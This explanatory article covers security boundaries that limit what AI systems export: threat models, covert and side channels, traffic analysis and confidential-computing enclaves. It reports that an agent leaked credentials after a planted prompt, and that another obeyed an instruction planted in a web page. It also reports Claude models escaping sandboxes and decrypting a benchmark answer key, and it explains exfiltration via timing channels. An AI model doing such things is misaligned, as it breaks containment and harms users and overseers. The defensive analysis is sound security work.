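# Cryptographically sealed boundaries that restrict what data an AI system can export

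## What a sealed boundary protects, and from whom

A cryptographically sealed boundary is a combination of hardware, encryption and network controls around an AI system that lets only permitted data leave. Companies build these boundaries to protect valuable trained models from theft and to keep users' data private, often on computers that someone else owns. Engineers call any flow of data out of a system *egress*, whether it is intended, such as an answer to a customer, or unintended, such as a password leaked in a web request. The *boundary* separates the components trusted with protected data from everything else.

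A machine with no connections would leak very little, but it also couldn't answer anyone. Its designer therefore has to decide which data may leave and consider what else could leave with it.

### What is inside

The most valuable thing inside the boundary is usually the model's weights, the numbers that training produces. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 study by the research organisation RAND, concentrated on weights because they are the result of everything expensive about building a model, while a stolen copy is cheap to use. A thief also needs the model's architecture, which is small and hard to keep secret, and enough computing power to run the model, which RAND estimated would cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (word-pieces). The developer's restrictions and monitoring would not apply to the stolen copy.

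Users' data means the prompts and files people send and the answers they get back. *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a design paper by the security company Pattern Labs and Claude's developer, Anthropic, describes three parties: the model's owner, the data's owner, and the provider whose machines run the model. Each owner wants to keep its secrets from the other two parties, and the provider wants to assure both owners that it cannot read what it hosts.

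Credentials are the passwords, access tokens and cryptographic keys that a program uses to prove it is allowed to do something. They are valuable mainly for the access they give. The model's own messages (answers, commands to tools, notes to other models) need protection too, because a competitor can learn from them. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft standard from an industry task force, lists outputs among the critical assets for that reason. Messages could also carry any of the other assets.

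A limit on the volume of output can protect a model's weights but does almost nothing to protect the key that unlocks them. Suppose an inference server, a machine that holds a model's weights and produces its outputs, carries a model of 1 terabyte (TB), or 1,000 gigabytes (GB), and sends out 1,000 GB of output a day. A thief who wants all the weights has to move as much data as the server normally sends in a day, which somebody could notice. The 256-bit secret key that unlocks the stored copy of the weights is 32 bytes long, about thirty billion times smaller, and would fit in a single web address. A client's confidential file, such as the draft terms of a merger, is somewhere between the two in size, but a rival may want only one number from it, the price. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) makes a similar point about research secrets, some of which a person can pass on in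 a brief conversation.

### Who might take it

An outside thief starts with the least access. On the network, the thief can see where encrypted traffic goes, when, and how much of it there is, but not what it contains. The thief may also manage to copy encrypted weights from a storage service and keep them in the hope of getting the key later, a tactic called "harvest now, decrypt later". The thief can also open an account and ask questions. eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026) reports a warning from US agencies that six China-based firms had extracted capabilities from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok by distillation, which means training their own models on another model's answers. Distillation doesn't require any weights to cross a boundary, because it uses the answers the system is meant to give.

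The machine's operator, or an insider at the developer, starts with much more access. Whoever administers an ordinary computer can read its memory, copy its disks, record its traffic and restart it with different software. Pattern Labs and Anthropic therefore assume that an attacker completely controls everything outside the enclave, a hardware-isolated area whose memory should stay unreadable even to the operator. Insiders can also misuse their permissions. A developer may keep the weights' key in a key management service (KMS), which releases or uses keys only as a set policy allows, but an administrator who can edit that policy can give themselves permission to decrypt the weights. A 2026 commentary, *Closing the AI Security Gap*, reports that in April 2026 an unauthorised group reached Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model on limited release, through access the company had given a contractor.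 Reaching a model is a smaller loss than copying its weights, but encryption doesn't stop someone who misuses a valid permission.

An attacker who controls the inference software is in the best position to steal data, because that program must have the weights and the client's file in readable form, and it writes every answer that goes out. The attacker may have altered the program while the company was building it, planted code in a library it uses, or found a bug in the way it parses input. Pattern Labs and Anthropic call the build environment "an extremely fruitful target", and cite a 2016 conference talk which showed that one set of enclave-building tools were downloaded over an unencrypted connection, so anyone with enough access to the network could have replaced them.

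A sealed boundary also protects against the AI itself when it works as an agent, a model that acts through tools such as a shell, files or a network. An agent can read whatever its tools can read and send whatever they can send. It can't see its own weights directly, so it would need a tool that can open the file to take them. An agent is dangerous because it follows instructions so readily. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes an internal test from February 2026 in which a researcher tricked an employee into giving the coding agent Claude Code a prompt that looked like routine setup. One step was to read the employee's cloud credentials and send them to an outside address. The agent did so in 24 of 25 runs. Because the employee had typed in the instructions himself, filters that look for departures from the user's wishes had nothing unusual to detect.

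An agent can also misbehave with no attacker involved. Anthropic has seen Claude models escape a sandbox, an environment that limits what the program inside can reach, in order to finish a task. It has also seen a model work out which benchmark it was taking to decrypt the answer key. A model can do such things without malice if a restriction stands between it and its goal. Thiergart and colleagues treat misaligned or compromised models as a distinct form of insider threat, but their first draft leaves specific countermeasures to later versions. For *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked more than twenty leaders and experts what the field should work on. Threat models of AI systems attacking their own hosting infrastructure ranked fifth for cost-effectiveness. People in the field take the threat from agents seriously, but they have written much less about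 it than about spies.

An attacker can hold more than one of these positions. An outsider who plants a sentence in a web page may hijack an agent inside the boundary, where it is much easier to steal data.

### How strong an attacker

A threat depends on the attacker's position and resources. RAND sorted attackers by their resources and defined five security levels (SL) for model weights, according to which attackers a system could withstand.

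| Level | Whom the system can withstand |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and mass attacks aimed at nobody in particular |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making opportunistic, moderate-effort attempts |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions, including many intelligence agencies |
| SL5 | Plausibly, most top-priority operations by the most capable states |

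The security levels address insiders only from SL3 upward, although RAND counts insiders among the biggest risks for a system that stops at SL2. The experts RAND interviewed disagreed sharply about defending against stronger attackers. Some thought the SL3 measures were sufficient against everybody, while others doubted that any system could seriously hinder a state's top-priority operation. Thiergart and colleagues compare such an operation to 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge, working for years on a budget of up to $1 billion. In 2024 RAND wrote that SL5 was "currently not possible". The task force behind the draft standard wants to make it achievable for developers by 2028 or 2029.

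The leading developers are at about the middle of the scale. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*, writes that the Financial Times reported on 4 December 2026 that security reviews placed OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3. Anthropic objected that RAND had made the assessments without access to its internal systems. That is a fair complaint about precision, but Faisal adds that Anthropic itself, in a risk report that August, had called sophisticated insiders and state attackers with chains of novel vulnerabilities "out of scope" for its current safeguards, and had said that no frontier developer met that bar. *Closing the AI Security Gap* had also put the industry at roughly SL3, with some measures at Anthropic that point towards SL4. These include a list of the only programs allowed to run and a cap on outgoing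 bandwidth, though Anthropic enforces the cap in the network and SL4 requires hardware enforcement.

The scale measures only how well weights are protected, so a company could reach SL4 and still let an agent send the client's merger terms to a stranger.

### Keys, signatures and hashes

Symmetric encryption uses the same key to encrypt and decrypt data. The example server's 256-bit key is one of 2²⁵⁶ possibilities, or about 10⁷⁷. Trying all of them at a billion billion per second would take about 10⁵¹ years, so sensible attackers try to get the key some other way. Symmetric encryption is awkward to set up because both ends need the same key, and somebody has to get it from one end to the other.

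Public-key encryption deals with that by using a pair of keys. The owner publishes the public key and keeps the private key secret. Anyone can encrypt with the public key, but only the private key can decrypt. This method is slow, so engineers mostly use it for small pieces of data, especially to deliver symmetric keys. In the design by Pattern Labs and Anthropic, the program in the enclave creates a new key pair, and the KMS encrypts the weights' key with the public key and sends back the result. Someone relaying the message can't read the weights' key. The KMS may also hold another key used only to encrypt, or "wrap", the weights' key in storage, so the secrecy of a terabyte of weights can depend on keeping a few dozen bytes secret.

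A digital signature also uses a pair of public and private keys. The signer computes a short value from the message and the private key, and anyone with the public key can check it. A valid signature shows who signed the message and that nobody has changed it since, but it does not hide the message's contents.

A hash is a fixed-length fingerprint of data of any length. SHA-384, a common hash function, reduces the whole terabyte of weights to 48 bytes. Changing one bit of the weights produces an unrecognisably different hash, and nobody should be able to construct two files with the same hash. Signers normally sign the hash instead of the file. Hardware can also sign the hash of a program it has loaded, which gives a remote party evidence of which code is running before the KMS releases a key to that code.

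This protection depends on certain mathematical problems being hard to solve, and that assumption now looks less safe. According to Faisal, the US National Security Agency warned on 2 December 2026 that undisclosed discoveries by AI companies posed a "significant threat" to cryptographic systems. Eight technology companies urged a move to post-quantum cryptography, which mainly means replacing today's public-key algorithms with ones meant to resist quantum computers. The new algorithms protect new traffic but not encrypted files that a thief has already copied.

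### The program that holds the key

Encryption stops anyone without the key from reading the data, but it doesn't restrict what a program with the key can do with that data. Words like "sealed" can obscure this.

Some program has to hold the decryption key, because a model normally computes on unencrypted numbers. Fully homomorphic encryption allows computation on encrypted data, but Pattern Labs and Anthropic judged in 2025 that it was not yet usable at the scale of AI inference. Their paper therefore requires the enclave program to decrypt weights and inputs, and to do nothing with them beyond what inference requires. Encryption does not enforce that limit, which depends on people having read the code and on the running program being the one they read.

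Suppose an attacker alters the example server's program in the build environment, so that the company records the hash of the altered program. The hardware correctly attests that the running program matches this hash, and the KMS releases the key. The program decrypts the weights and serves customers normally, encrypting each answer so that only the customer it is meant for can read it. But one customer is the attacker's accomplice, and the program fills that customer's answers with pieces of the weights.

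The guards at the exit see encrypted messages going to a paying customer and cannot tell them from any others by their content. If the accomplice receives 1% of the day's output, or 10 GB, the whole model can be copied out in 100 days. The client's file takes seconds, and the key fits in the first message. The encryption works perfectly throughout, because the company installed it to stop the operator from reading customers' answers, but it also hides the stolen data from the guards.

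Giving the guards a key as well would let them read the answers, but they could then leak them too, and a client who wanted privacy from the operator would lose some of it. The guards could still miss a theft, since the program can first encrypt the stolen pieces under the accomplice's public key. A guard who opens the message then finds what looks like random noise instead of prose. That is suspicious, so a careful thief would disguise it.

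Allowing only approved code to run reduces the risk of data getting out but does not eliminate it. Thiergart and colleagues warn of composition attacks, which combine individually authorised operations into a sequence that carries data out. They find that current confidential-computing hardware for AI chips has no mechanism to prevent these attacks.

By the same principle, a program cannot leak a secret it never had. Anthropic applies this to agents, reasoning that credentials kept out of the sandbox cannot leak from it, whether through a careless user, an inventive model or an attacker. If the credentials file in the February test had been out of the agent's reach, the agent could have followed the planted instructions all 25 times without sending anything of value.

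### Four layers

Designers respond by combining four layers. Encryption keeps weights, files and messages unreadable without a key in storage, on the network and, with enclaves, in memory. Key exchange delivers keys only to programs that have shown which code they are running. Partitioning splits the system into compartments, each with its own data, permissions and exits, so that one part can read the client's file while a different part has access to the internet. Monitoring inspects and limits the data that passes through the remaining exits.

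The experts consulted by Gekker and colleagues seem to want both permission frameworks for agents, which they ranked third in importance, and confidential computing, the use of enclaves to protect data during computation, which they ranked fourth. If the enclave is secure, encryption and key exchange keep out network thieves and the server's operator. They don't stop the hostile program on the example server, because it received its key legitimately. Only partitioning and monitoring are left to deal with that program, which is already inside the boundary and still has to communicate with its customers.

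## Confinement and the channels that encryption leaves open

The hostile program on the example server is a case of an old problem. *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (Lampson, 1973) describes a customer who gives data to a service that somebody else wrote. The customer can limit which data the service reads, but it is harder to stop the service from passing that data to the service's owner. Lampson called this the confinement problem. He pointed out that a leak usually leaves no evidence, unlike a bad computation, which produces wrong answers.

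### Lampson's three kinds of channel

Lampson described three kinds of channel through which a service can leak data. *Storage channels* are places where the service can write and its owner can later read, such as a permanent or temporary file. *Legitimate channels* are outputs the service is supposed to produce, such as the bill, which has to reach the owner and whose amount can encode data. A strict format for bills limits this leak to a few tens of bits at most, but Lampson thought eliminating it would take much more drastic measures. *Covert channels* are not meant to carry information at all, such as the service's effect on how busy the computer is.

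On the example server, log files and crash reports are storage channels, answers to customers are a legitimate channel, and the timing of each answer is a covert channel. The thief who filled answers to an accomplice with pieces of the weights used the legitimate channel.

The simplest way to confine a program is total isolation, where it calls no other program. Lampson thought this "quite impractical", because even ordinary input and output involve the operating system. His second rule lets a confined program call others if they are also confined, or if the customer trusts them. The operating system has to be trusted, so someone has to find and block every channel through it. Lampson doubted that anyone could do this rigorously for even a moderately complex system.

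Lampson proposed *masking* for legitimate and covert channels, in which the customer, not the service, determines what goes into the channel. The customer might work out the bill from a published price list, and the operating system might slow the program down until its effect on the machine matched what the customer specified. Lampson admitted that this could take a lot of resources. A customer willing to accept some leakage could limit its rate instead.

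### Covert channels and side channels

Lampson used "covert" only for the third group, but the term's meaning has since broadened. *A Guideline on Covert Channels* is part of the "Orange Book", the US Defense Department's 1980s criteria for evaluating secure computers. The guideline defines a covert channel as any channel, including one that uses storage, that a process can exploit to transfer information in violation of the system's security policy.

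A covert channel needs a sender inside the boundary that is trying to get data out. *Architectural Implications of Covert Channels* discusses the typical sender, a Trojan horse, an untrusted program that a malicious user has planted where it can run with access to secrets. A person who already has that access doesn't need a covert channel because they can pass the secret on directly.

In a side channel, an observer infers protected data from something the system reveals in normal use, such as the size of its encrypted packets, without anyone deliberately sending it. The same quantity, such as response time, can serve as a side channel or a covert channel. If hard questions take longer to answer, an observer who measures the delays learns something about the questions through a side channel. The delays are a covert channel when a hostile program deliberately delays certain answers to spell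 out a key.

Covert channels are usually worse than side channels, because the sender can choose the most valuable secret, repeat it and add error correction. But side channels can exist even when none of the code was written to leak data, so checking which program is running doesn't prevent them. Enclave hardware also has its own side channels.

### Noninterference

Goguen and Meseguer (1982), in *Security Policies and Security Models*, gave a precise definition of a system without such leaks. They modelled a system as a machine that receives commands from users and shows each user some output. One group of users is *noninterfering* with another if nothing the first group does affects what the second group sees. To check this, take any history of commands, delete all the commands from the first group, and run the machine again. For every user *u* in the second group:

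output to *u* after the full history = output to *u* after the history without the first group's commands

The equation has to hold for every possible history, and a difference of one bit in one history breaks it.

No useful AI system can keep its weights from affecting what customers see. If the weights had no effect, customers would get the same output from a trained model as from an empty one. An agent working with a client's file has the same difficulty. If it reads the merger terms in the file and then searches for relevant case law, its searches depend on those terms.

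Goguen and Meseguer allowed for exceptions. A policy can allow one group to affect another only through a named channel or under a stated condition, such as after someone has declassified a document. The example server's designer could name the answers as the approved channel and require noninterference everywhere else. That would rule out leaks through logs, invoices and timing, but it would not limit what the answers reveal. Distillation is a way of inferring unauthorised information from authorised information, a problem Goguen and Meseguer excluded from their approach.

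Researchers call deliberate release *declassification*. *Declassification*, by Sabelfeld and Sands, identifies the main security concern as whether an attacker can use the release mechanism to extract more than its designers intended. This is hard to judge when the released data is language. *MNC* (2026), a proposal for limiting what agents tell one another, warns that deleting words such as "medical" or "legal" from a message may not hide the private reason behind it. If an agent books flights to the same city for two chief executives and their bankers, a travel agent could guess that a merger is planned, even though the agent never mentioned one. Current designs for agents promise less than noninterference. *Agent libOS* (2026) describes a system for running agents that ties each approved release to a particular recipient and a particular piece of data, but states that the system does not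 establish noninterference or control what the recipient does next.

Noninterference is a more reasonable goal between two customers of the same server, since neither is supposed to learn anything about the other, but it still requires giving up some efficiency. Servers save work by caching the intermediate results for a text they have recently processed, so that the next request beginning with the same text finishes sooner. If customers share a cache, one of them can infer from a fast response that another has recently sent the same text. A rival with a copy of a draft contract could check whether anyone had been working on it.

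Sun and Xiao (2026) found in *Where the Savings Go* that delaying the fast response until it looks like a slow one doesn't hide whether a text is cached, because the saved time moves to the requests waiting behind it. On an otherwise idle server, a cached text of 1,024 tokens made each of the 16 requests behind it finish 68 to 69 milliseconds earlier. They measured an attacker's *advantage*, the chance of answering "cached" when the text is cached minus the chance of giving that answer when it isn't, so 1 is perfect and 0 is guessing. With recorded production traffic running at up to half the server's capacity, one attempt gave an advantage of at least 0.98 for texts of 256 tokens or more.

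Sun and Xiao also proved that any benefit a customer can observe from other customers' cached text reveals something about that text. A provider that prevents this leak must therefore keep all the savings from sharing the cache. They recommend separate caches for parties that need isolation from each other. They tested their own servers, not commercial services. Commercial providers already separate caches by organisation, workspace or account, but the problem remains where a reseller sends many people's requests through one account.

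### How much a channel can carry

If a designer can't close a channel, the next best option is to know how fast it can leak data. *Channel capacity* is the most information, in bits, that a channel can reliably carry per use or per second. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely.

Suppose the example server sends a million responses a day, and the hostile program encodes one bit in each by either sending it at once or delaying it slightly. The thief only has to see when the encrypted packets pass, and doesn't need to be a customer. The channel carries a million bits a day, or 125 kB. That is enough for about 3,900 keys of 256 bits, and the first key takes 22 seconds to leak. The 1 TB of weights is 8 trillion bits and would take 8 million days, or about 22,000 years.

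A cap on outgoing bandwidth wouldn't protect the weights from a thief who already holds an encrypted copy and is waiting for the key. The key could leak through the timing of responses, because delaying a response adds no bytes to it.

Real networks add delays of their own, so the thief will misread some bits. If each bit has the same probability *p* of arriving wrong, independently of the others, the capacity per response is

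C = 1 + *p* log₂ *p* + (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*)

With no errors C is 1, and with *p* = 0.5 the thief might as well toss a coin and C is 0. In between, capacity falls faster than one might expect, but it takes a lot of noise to make the channel useless:

| Bits misread | Capacity per response | 256-bit keys per day |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 bit | about 3,900 |
| 11% | 0.5 bits | about 1,950 |
| 45% | 0.007 bits | about 28 |
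| 49% | 0.0003 bits | about 1 |

These figures are upper limits, and a sender can approach them by spreading each secret over many responses with an error-correcting code. Adding noise slows the leak but doesn't stop it. Lampson had made the same point without the calculations: with suitable encoding, information can get through a noisy channel however small the program's effect on the system, as long as the effect isn't zero.

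The Orange Book's *A Guideline on Covert Channels* gives numerical thresholds for leakage. It classes anything above 100 bits per second as high, because many computer terminals ran at about that speed and a system that leaks that fast can hardly be called secure. Channels below 1 bit per second are acceptable in most settings. If a channel might exceed one bit in ten seconds, the system should if possible be able to record its use, so that administrators can detect a serious leak. Some leakage is tolerated because slowing a covert channel often slows legitimate users too. Steven Lipner had reached a harsher conclusion in 1975, writing in a passage quoted in Purdue University lecture slides that closing covert channels seems to impose "a direct and unreasonable performance penalty".

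These limits make more sense for documents than for keys. At 1 bit per second, a 3,000-character page takes almost seven hours to leak, but a 256-bit key takes a little over four minutes. Even at one bit every ten seconds, the key leaks in 43 minutes. The timing channel on the example server runs at about 12 bits per second, well below the rate the Orange Book considers "high".

### What encrypted traffic gives away

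Side channels also affect ordinary users whose provider has no hostile program on its servers. Transport Layer Security (TLS), the encryption that protects web traffic, hides a message's content but not its length, since encryption adds only a small constant to the original length. Chatbots make this leak worse by streaming, sending each token or small group of tokens as soon as the model produces it, so an eavesdropper sees a long series of sizes and delays. Soleimani, Jia and colleagues (2025) showed that techniques that speed up inference, such as speculative decoding, make those sizes and delays depend on the user's input.

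In *Whisper Leak*, McDonald and Bar Or (2025) at Microsoft tested whether someone who only watches this traffic could identify conversations on a sensitive topic. With help from a language model, they wrote 100 versions of a question about the legality of money laundering. They sent each version 100 times to each of 28 commercial models, mixed with 11,716 unrelated questions from Quora, and recorded the sizes and timing of the encrypted replies. They then trained three kinds of classifier to separate the topic from the rest and tested them on 20 phrasings kept out of training.

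Each classifier's score is the area under its precision–recall curve. A score of 100% means finding every target conversation with no false alarms, and guessing scores about 50%. The best classifier scored above 97% on 17 of the 28 models. Target conversations with Amazon's and Google's models were harder to identify, with scores from 71% to 84%. In most cases, packet sizes alone were enough to identify the target conversations.

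McDonald and Bar Or also estimated how well an eavesdropper would do if only one conversation in 10,000 was about the target topic. For 17 models, they projected that the eavesdropper could catch between 5% and 20% of those conversations with no false alarms. This is their weakest result, because they tested too few background questions (11,716) to rule out a false alarm rate of one in 50,000. An eavesdropper who catches 20% of targets finds only one per 50,000 conversations, so that rate would halve the precision. McDonald and Bar Or call the figures projections and advise reading them conservatively, and they tested only one topic.

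The researchers started telling providers about the leak in June 2025. OpenAI and xAI had fixes in place by August, Mistral by September and Microsoft's Azure by October. Other providers declined to act or never replied. Microsoft's *Whisper Leak* (2025), a blog post published with the study, describes OpenAI's fix, which Azure copied. The fix adds a field of random text of varying length to each piece of a streamed response, so that the packet's size no longer reveals the token's length. Mistral did something similar.

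In September 2026, Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues published a larger study, *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks*, for which they recorded 60,000 encrypted exchanges with ten models. Their classifier identified the model correctly 97.7% of the time. When the model was known, they could tell from the reply packets alone which of six kinds of request the user had made, such as code generation or summarising, 67% of the time, compared with 17% for guessing. Telling ten equally likely models apart takes 3.32 bits of information, and they found that the sizes of packet bursts supplied 3.02 of them.

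The same researchers recorded 2,838 runs in which teams of agents worked on a task. A classifier could use the traffic between the agents and their model to identify which of ten types of task they were doing, with up to 90.7% accuracy. With traffic from only one agent, its accuracy was 66.5% or 78%, depending on how the team was organised. Contract analysis was one of the ten types, so an observer might learn that the client's agents were reviewing a contract, but not the price in it.

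In these laboratory tests, Pouryousef and colleagues ran small open models on their own server, and their classifiers only had to choose among models and tasks they had seen in training. A real eavesdropper faces more variety. But the leak comes from streaming and the way the work is organised, and commercial services share both features.

### What it costs to hide size and timing

*Padding* adds meaningless bytes to hide a message's true length. If every packet is padded to the same length, sizes reveal only the number of packets. Random padding adds less data but gives weaker protection. On one model hosted by Microsoft, McDonald and Bar Or found that adding random text reduced the classifier's score from 97.5% to 92.9%. Microsoft says this fix leaves no practical risk. The small drop can matter when the target topic is rare, because even a classifier with a high score can then produce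 many false alarms. In the main experiment, the best classifier for one model scored 93.4%, but its projected precision was only 2.3% when the eavesdropper tried to catch a tenth of the target conversations, which means more than 40 false alarms for each hit. There were still no projected false alarms when the eavesdropper tried to catch only one in twenty. The fix probably defeats mass surveillance for now, but it offers less protection to someone who is already under suspicion.

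*Batching* holds back several tokens and sends them together, which leaves fewer sizes and delays to observe but makes the reply jerkier. In McDonald and Bar Or's simulations, batches of five removed most of the risk for most models, but the score for OpenAI's GPT-4o mini fell only from 98.2% to 94.8%. Alibaba's models already sent more than four tokens at a time and were still among the most vulnerable. Injecting fake packets kept the reply smooth but doubled or tripled the traffic, and it also lowered the score for GPT-4o mini by only a few points.

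All of these measures hide size better than timing. Pouryousef and colleagues removed all size information from the agents' traffic, and their classifier still identified the task 54% to 59% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing.

An attacker can average away random delays, the natural defence against timing leaks, by taking several measurements. Sun and Xiao calculated that reducing the attacker's advantage to 0.1 against a shared cache would require delaying every response by an average of 0.15 to 4.9 seconds, roughly 9 to 16 times the timing difference being hidden. *Mirage* (2026) describes a defence with less overhead, which delays only the requests of users who seem to be probing the cache, to about the time an uncached request would take. Sun and Xiao object to defences that react to suspicious behaviour because an attacker may need only one attempt. This objection seems to apply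 to *Mirage*, which leaves requests undelayed during an initial grace period.

*Fixed-rate release* is the thorough solution. A separate component sends packets of one size at regular intervals and fills them with padding when there is nothing to send. This applies Lampson's masking to a network. The program no longer controls the size or timing of what goes out, so an observer or accomplice can learn nothing from them. The stream must continue while the client is idle, or its starts and stops will reveal when the client is working.

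The example server sends 1,000 GB a day. If its traffic peaks at three times the average, a fixed rate high enough for the peaks means sending 3,000 GB a day, two thirds of it padding. A lower rate needs less padding but makes customers wait at busy times.

A perfectly regular schedule is also hard to keep. In a small-scale test, Sun and Xiao held back each step's output until a deadline based on how long that step normally takes. With no safety margin, the attacker's advantage was 0.98, because the chip ran slightly faster after being idle and so missed fewer deadlines when cached text had reduced its work. A margin of 2% reduced the advantage to 0.55, and a margin of 5% seemed to eliminate it. When they repeated the test, however, they could still read a signal at nominal margins of 3%, 5% and 7%. They traced the signal to variations of about 10 microseconds in the release timer.

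Fixed-rate release does not restrict what the packets contain, so the hostile program can still hide stolen data in the wording of ordinary prose, a method called steganography.

An *air gap*, meaning no network connection at all, comes closest to Lampson's total isolation. It leaves an eavesdropper no traffic to observe, but it suits a stored copy of the weights better than a server with customers. If people inside still need to get answers out, someone has to carry them, and a portable drive that can hold a day's answers from the example server can also hold the whole model.

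## Trusted hardware that encrypts a computation while it runs

Controls on network traffic don't stop a server's operator from reading the weights and the client's file from the server's memory. Enclaves, also called trusted execution environments (TEEs), are meant to prevent this by keeping that memory encrypted while the program runs.

### How an enclave works

On cloud servers, an enclave is usually a whole virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own operating system. AMD's version is SEV-SNP and Intel's is TDX. An older Intel technology, SGX, is still in use. The hypervisor, the software that runs the virtual machines on a server, can normally read everything in their memory. *AMD SEV-SNP* (Asad, McClurg and Woodhead, 2026) explains how AMD's hardware prevents this.

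A small security processor on the processor chip creates a random key for each virtual machine and loads it into the memory controller, which moves data between the chip and the memory modules. Data is readable inside the chip, but the controller encrypts it when it leaves and decrypts it when it returns. The hypervisor has no access to the key, so it gets only ciphertext if it reads the virtual machine's memory.

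Encryption alone would still let the hypervisor tamper with memory it can't read, for example by restoring an old copy of some data or swapping two pieces. AMD processors with SEV-SNP therefore keep a table that records who owns each 4-kilobyte page of memory and the address where the owner expects to find it. The processor checks this table when the virtual machine uses its private memory, and raises an error if the entry doesn't match. SEV-SNP isn't designed to prevent the hypervisor from switching the virtual machine off.

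An enclave also disables debugging tools such as breakpoints and traces, which would let an operator watch the program run. NVIDIA's graphics processors (GPUs), which do most of the computing for AI models, have a confidential mode with similar restrictions. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) reports that this mode blocks the usual profiling tools and makes fine-grained timers unreliable, because both could leak data.

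The hardware hashes the virtual machine's initial contents at start-up. A key management service checks the signed hash, called an attestation, before it releases a key.

### From storage to the GPU and back

Suppose the example server spreads its 1 TB model over eight NVIDIA B200 GPUs, each with about 183 GB of usable memory. The host's ordinary software fetches the encrypted weights from storage and passes them to the enclave on the main processor (CPU). The enclave obtains the key and decrypts the weights in its protected memory.

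The GPUs can't access that memory, so the enclave has to encrypt the weights again for the GPUs and copy them to a staging area in ordinary memory, called a *bounce buffer*. The GPUs fetch the weights from there and decrypt them. Asad and Grunseid measured about 10 GB per second per GPU on this route, so eight GPUs loading 125 GB each would need about 13 seconds.

A client's prompt takes a similar path. The client's computer encrypts it so that only the enclave can read it, and the host forwards it. The enclave decrypts the prompt, turns it into tokens and sends them to the GPU through the bounce buffer. Each new token comes back the same way, and the enclave encrypts the answer for the client. The host handles all of this traffic but sees only ciphertext and its size and timing.

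Inside the GPU, the weights and the prompt are unencrypted. NVIDIA's system encrypts the CPU's memory, the link between CPU and GPU and, on the Blackwell generation, the links between GPUs (Verma and Drean, 2026, *How does NVIDIA Confidential Computing impact inference and training performance?*). The previous generation, Hopper, leaves the links between GPUs unencrypted. Outsiders have trouble checking how well the GPU protects its own memory. Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2026) describe proprietary components and undocumented functions in NVIDIA's system in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*.

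### Three ways to include the accelerator

Pattern Labs and Anthropic compare three designs for accelerators (the GPUs and similar chips that run AI models), including the route through two enclaves.

| Design | Where the data is readable | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Native support, one enclave | Only in the accelerator | The accelerator must obtain and protect the keys itself |
| Native support, two enclaves | In the CPU enclave and the accelerator | Both devices, and the code on the CPU, must be secure |
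| Bridged accelerator | In the CPU enclave, in the accelerator and on the link between them | Someone who can observe the link can read the data |

If the only enclave is on the accelerator, the CPU just forwards data it can't read, so there is less software to trust. In a bridged design, the accelerator has no confidential mode or doesn't use it. Instead, the machine's hardware may reserve the accelerator for the CPU enclave, or the designers may treat an entire virtual machine, including the accelerator, as the enclave. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that bridging is "not airtight".

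Anthropic's plan is closest to the bridged design, because some accelerators don't fully support confidential computing. Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* describes a small program, the loader, which runs in its own virtual machine and is the only part of the inference server that handles decrypted data. The loader accepts only code that several engineers have reviewed and the company's build system has then signed. The rest of the server can change often without putting the weights at risk.

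The loader would stop a thief who took over the rest of the inference software. It gives much less protection against a dishonest cloud provider, because Anthropic says it will rely on its providers to secure the hypervisor and the data centre until there is an established way to share encrypted memory with accelerators.

### Enclaves and sandboxes face opposite ways

An enclave protects the program inside it from the rest of the machine, unlike a sandbox, which protects the rest of the machine and the network from the program it contains.

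Suppose the client's agent runs in an enclave with open access to the internet. After reading the merger terms, it looks up case law and opens a web page where an attacker has planted an instruction to send the file to a certain address. The agent obeys and uploads the file over an encrypted connection, so the operator can't see what it sent. The merger terms have leaked even though the enclave worked as designed. The hypervisor still can't read the enclave's memory, and the program's hash is still correct because the attacker changed what the agent read, not its code. As Asad and colleagues put it, SEV-SNP protects the environment, "not the program running inside it".

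If the same agent runs on an ordinary server, in a sandbox that lets it connect only to a legal database, it can't reach the attacker's address, but the operator can read the merger terms in the server's memory.

A boundary against export by the AI therefore needs both an enclave and a limit on where the AI can send data. In Pattern Labs and Anthropic's design, the enclave can communicate only through one tunnel to the host, where a proxy can hold a list of permitted services. The enclave stops the host from reading the file, and the proxy limits where the agent can send it. This works against an outsider who hijacks the agent, but less well against the operator, who controls the proxy and could add an address to the list before planting their own instruction.

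If the restrictions ran inside the enclave, the operator would no longer control them. AMD's hardware supports several privilege levels within one protected virtual machine, so a small control program could restrict an agent that runs with fewer permissions. The hardware would also measure the control program's code at start-up. Anthropic is considering a similar restriction for model weights, which would limit outgoing bandwidth from servers that hold them in readable form.

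### What the protection costs

In *The Serialized Bridge*, Yin and Wang (2026) found that NVIDIA's B300 GPU multiplied matrices at 99.8% of its normal speed in confidential mode, but throughput fell by 13% to 27% when they served language models. They traced most of the loss to the connection between the CPU enclave and the GPU.

The CPU directs the GPU with a stream of short commands, and confidential mode adds a delay to each one. Asad and Grunseid measured about 12 extra microseconds per command on a B200. In a synthetic test, each token required about 181 commands and took 2.41 times as long to produce in confidential mode. When they recorded the whole sequence of commands on the GPU and replayed it with a single command, the ratio fell to 1.04.

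This explains why published figures differ so much. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX*, a study of the older Hopper generation, reports results in the middle of the range.

| Hardware | Workload | Cost of confidential mode | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| One H100 | Serving two models | 17.7% and 21.1% less throughput | *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026) |
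| Up to eight B200s | Serving, tuned software | 1–3% less throughput | Asad and Grunseid |
| B200 | Serving, standard software | 30–40% less throughput | Asad and Grunseid |
| Eight B300s | Serving one request at a time, untuned software | 118% longer between tokens | Verma and Drean |
| Eight B200s | Training | 10–13% less throughput | Asad and Grunseid |
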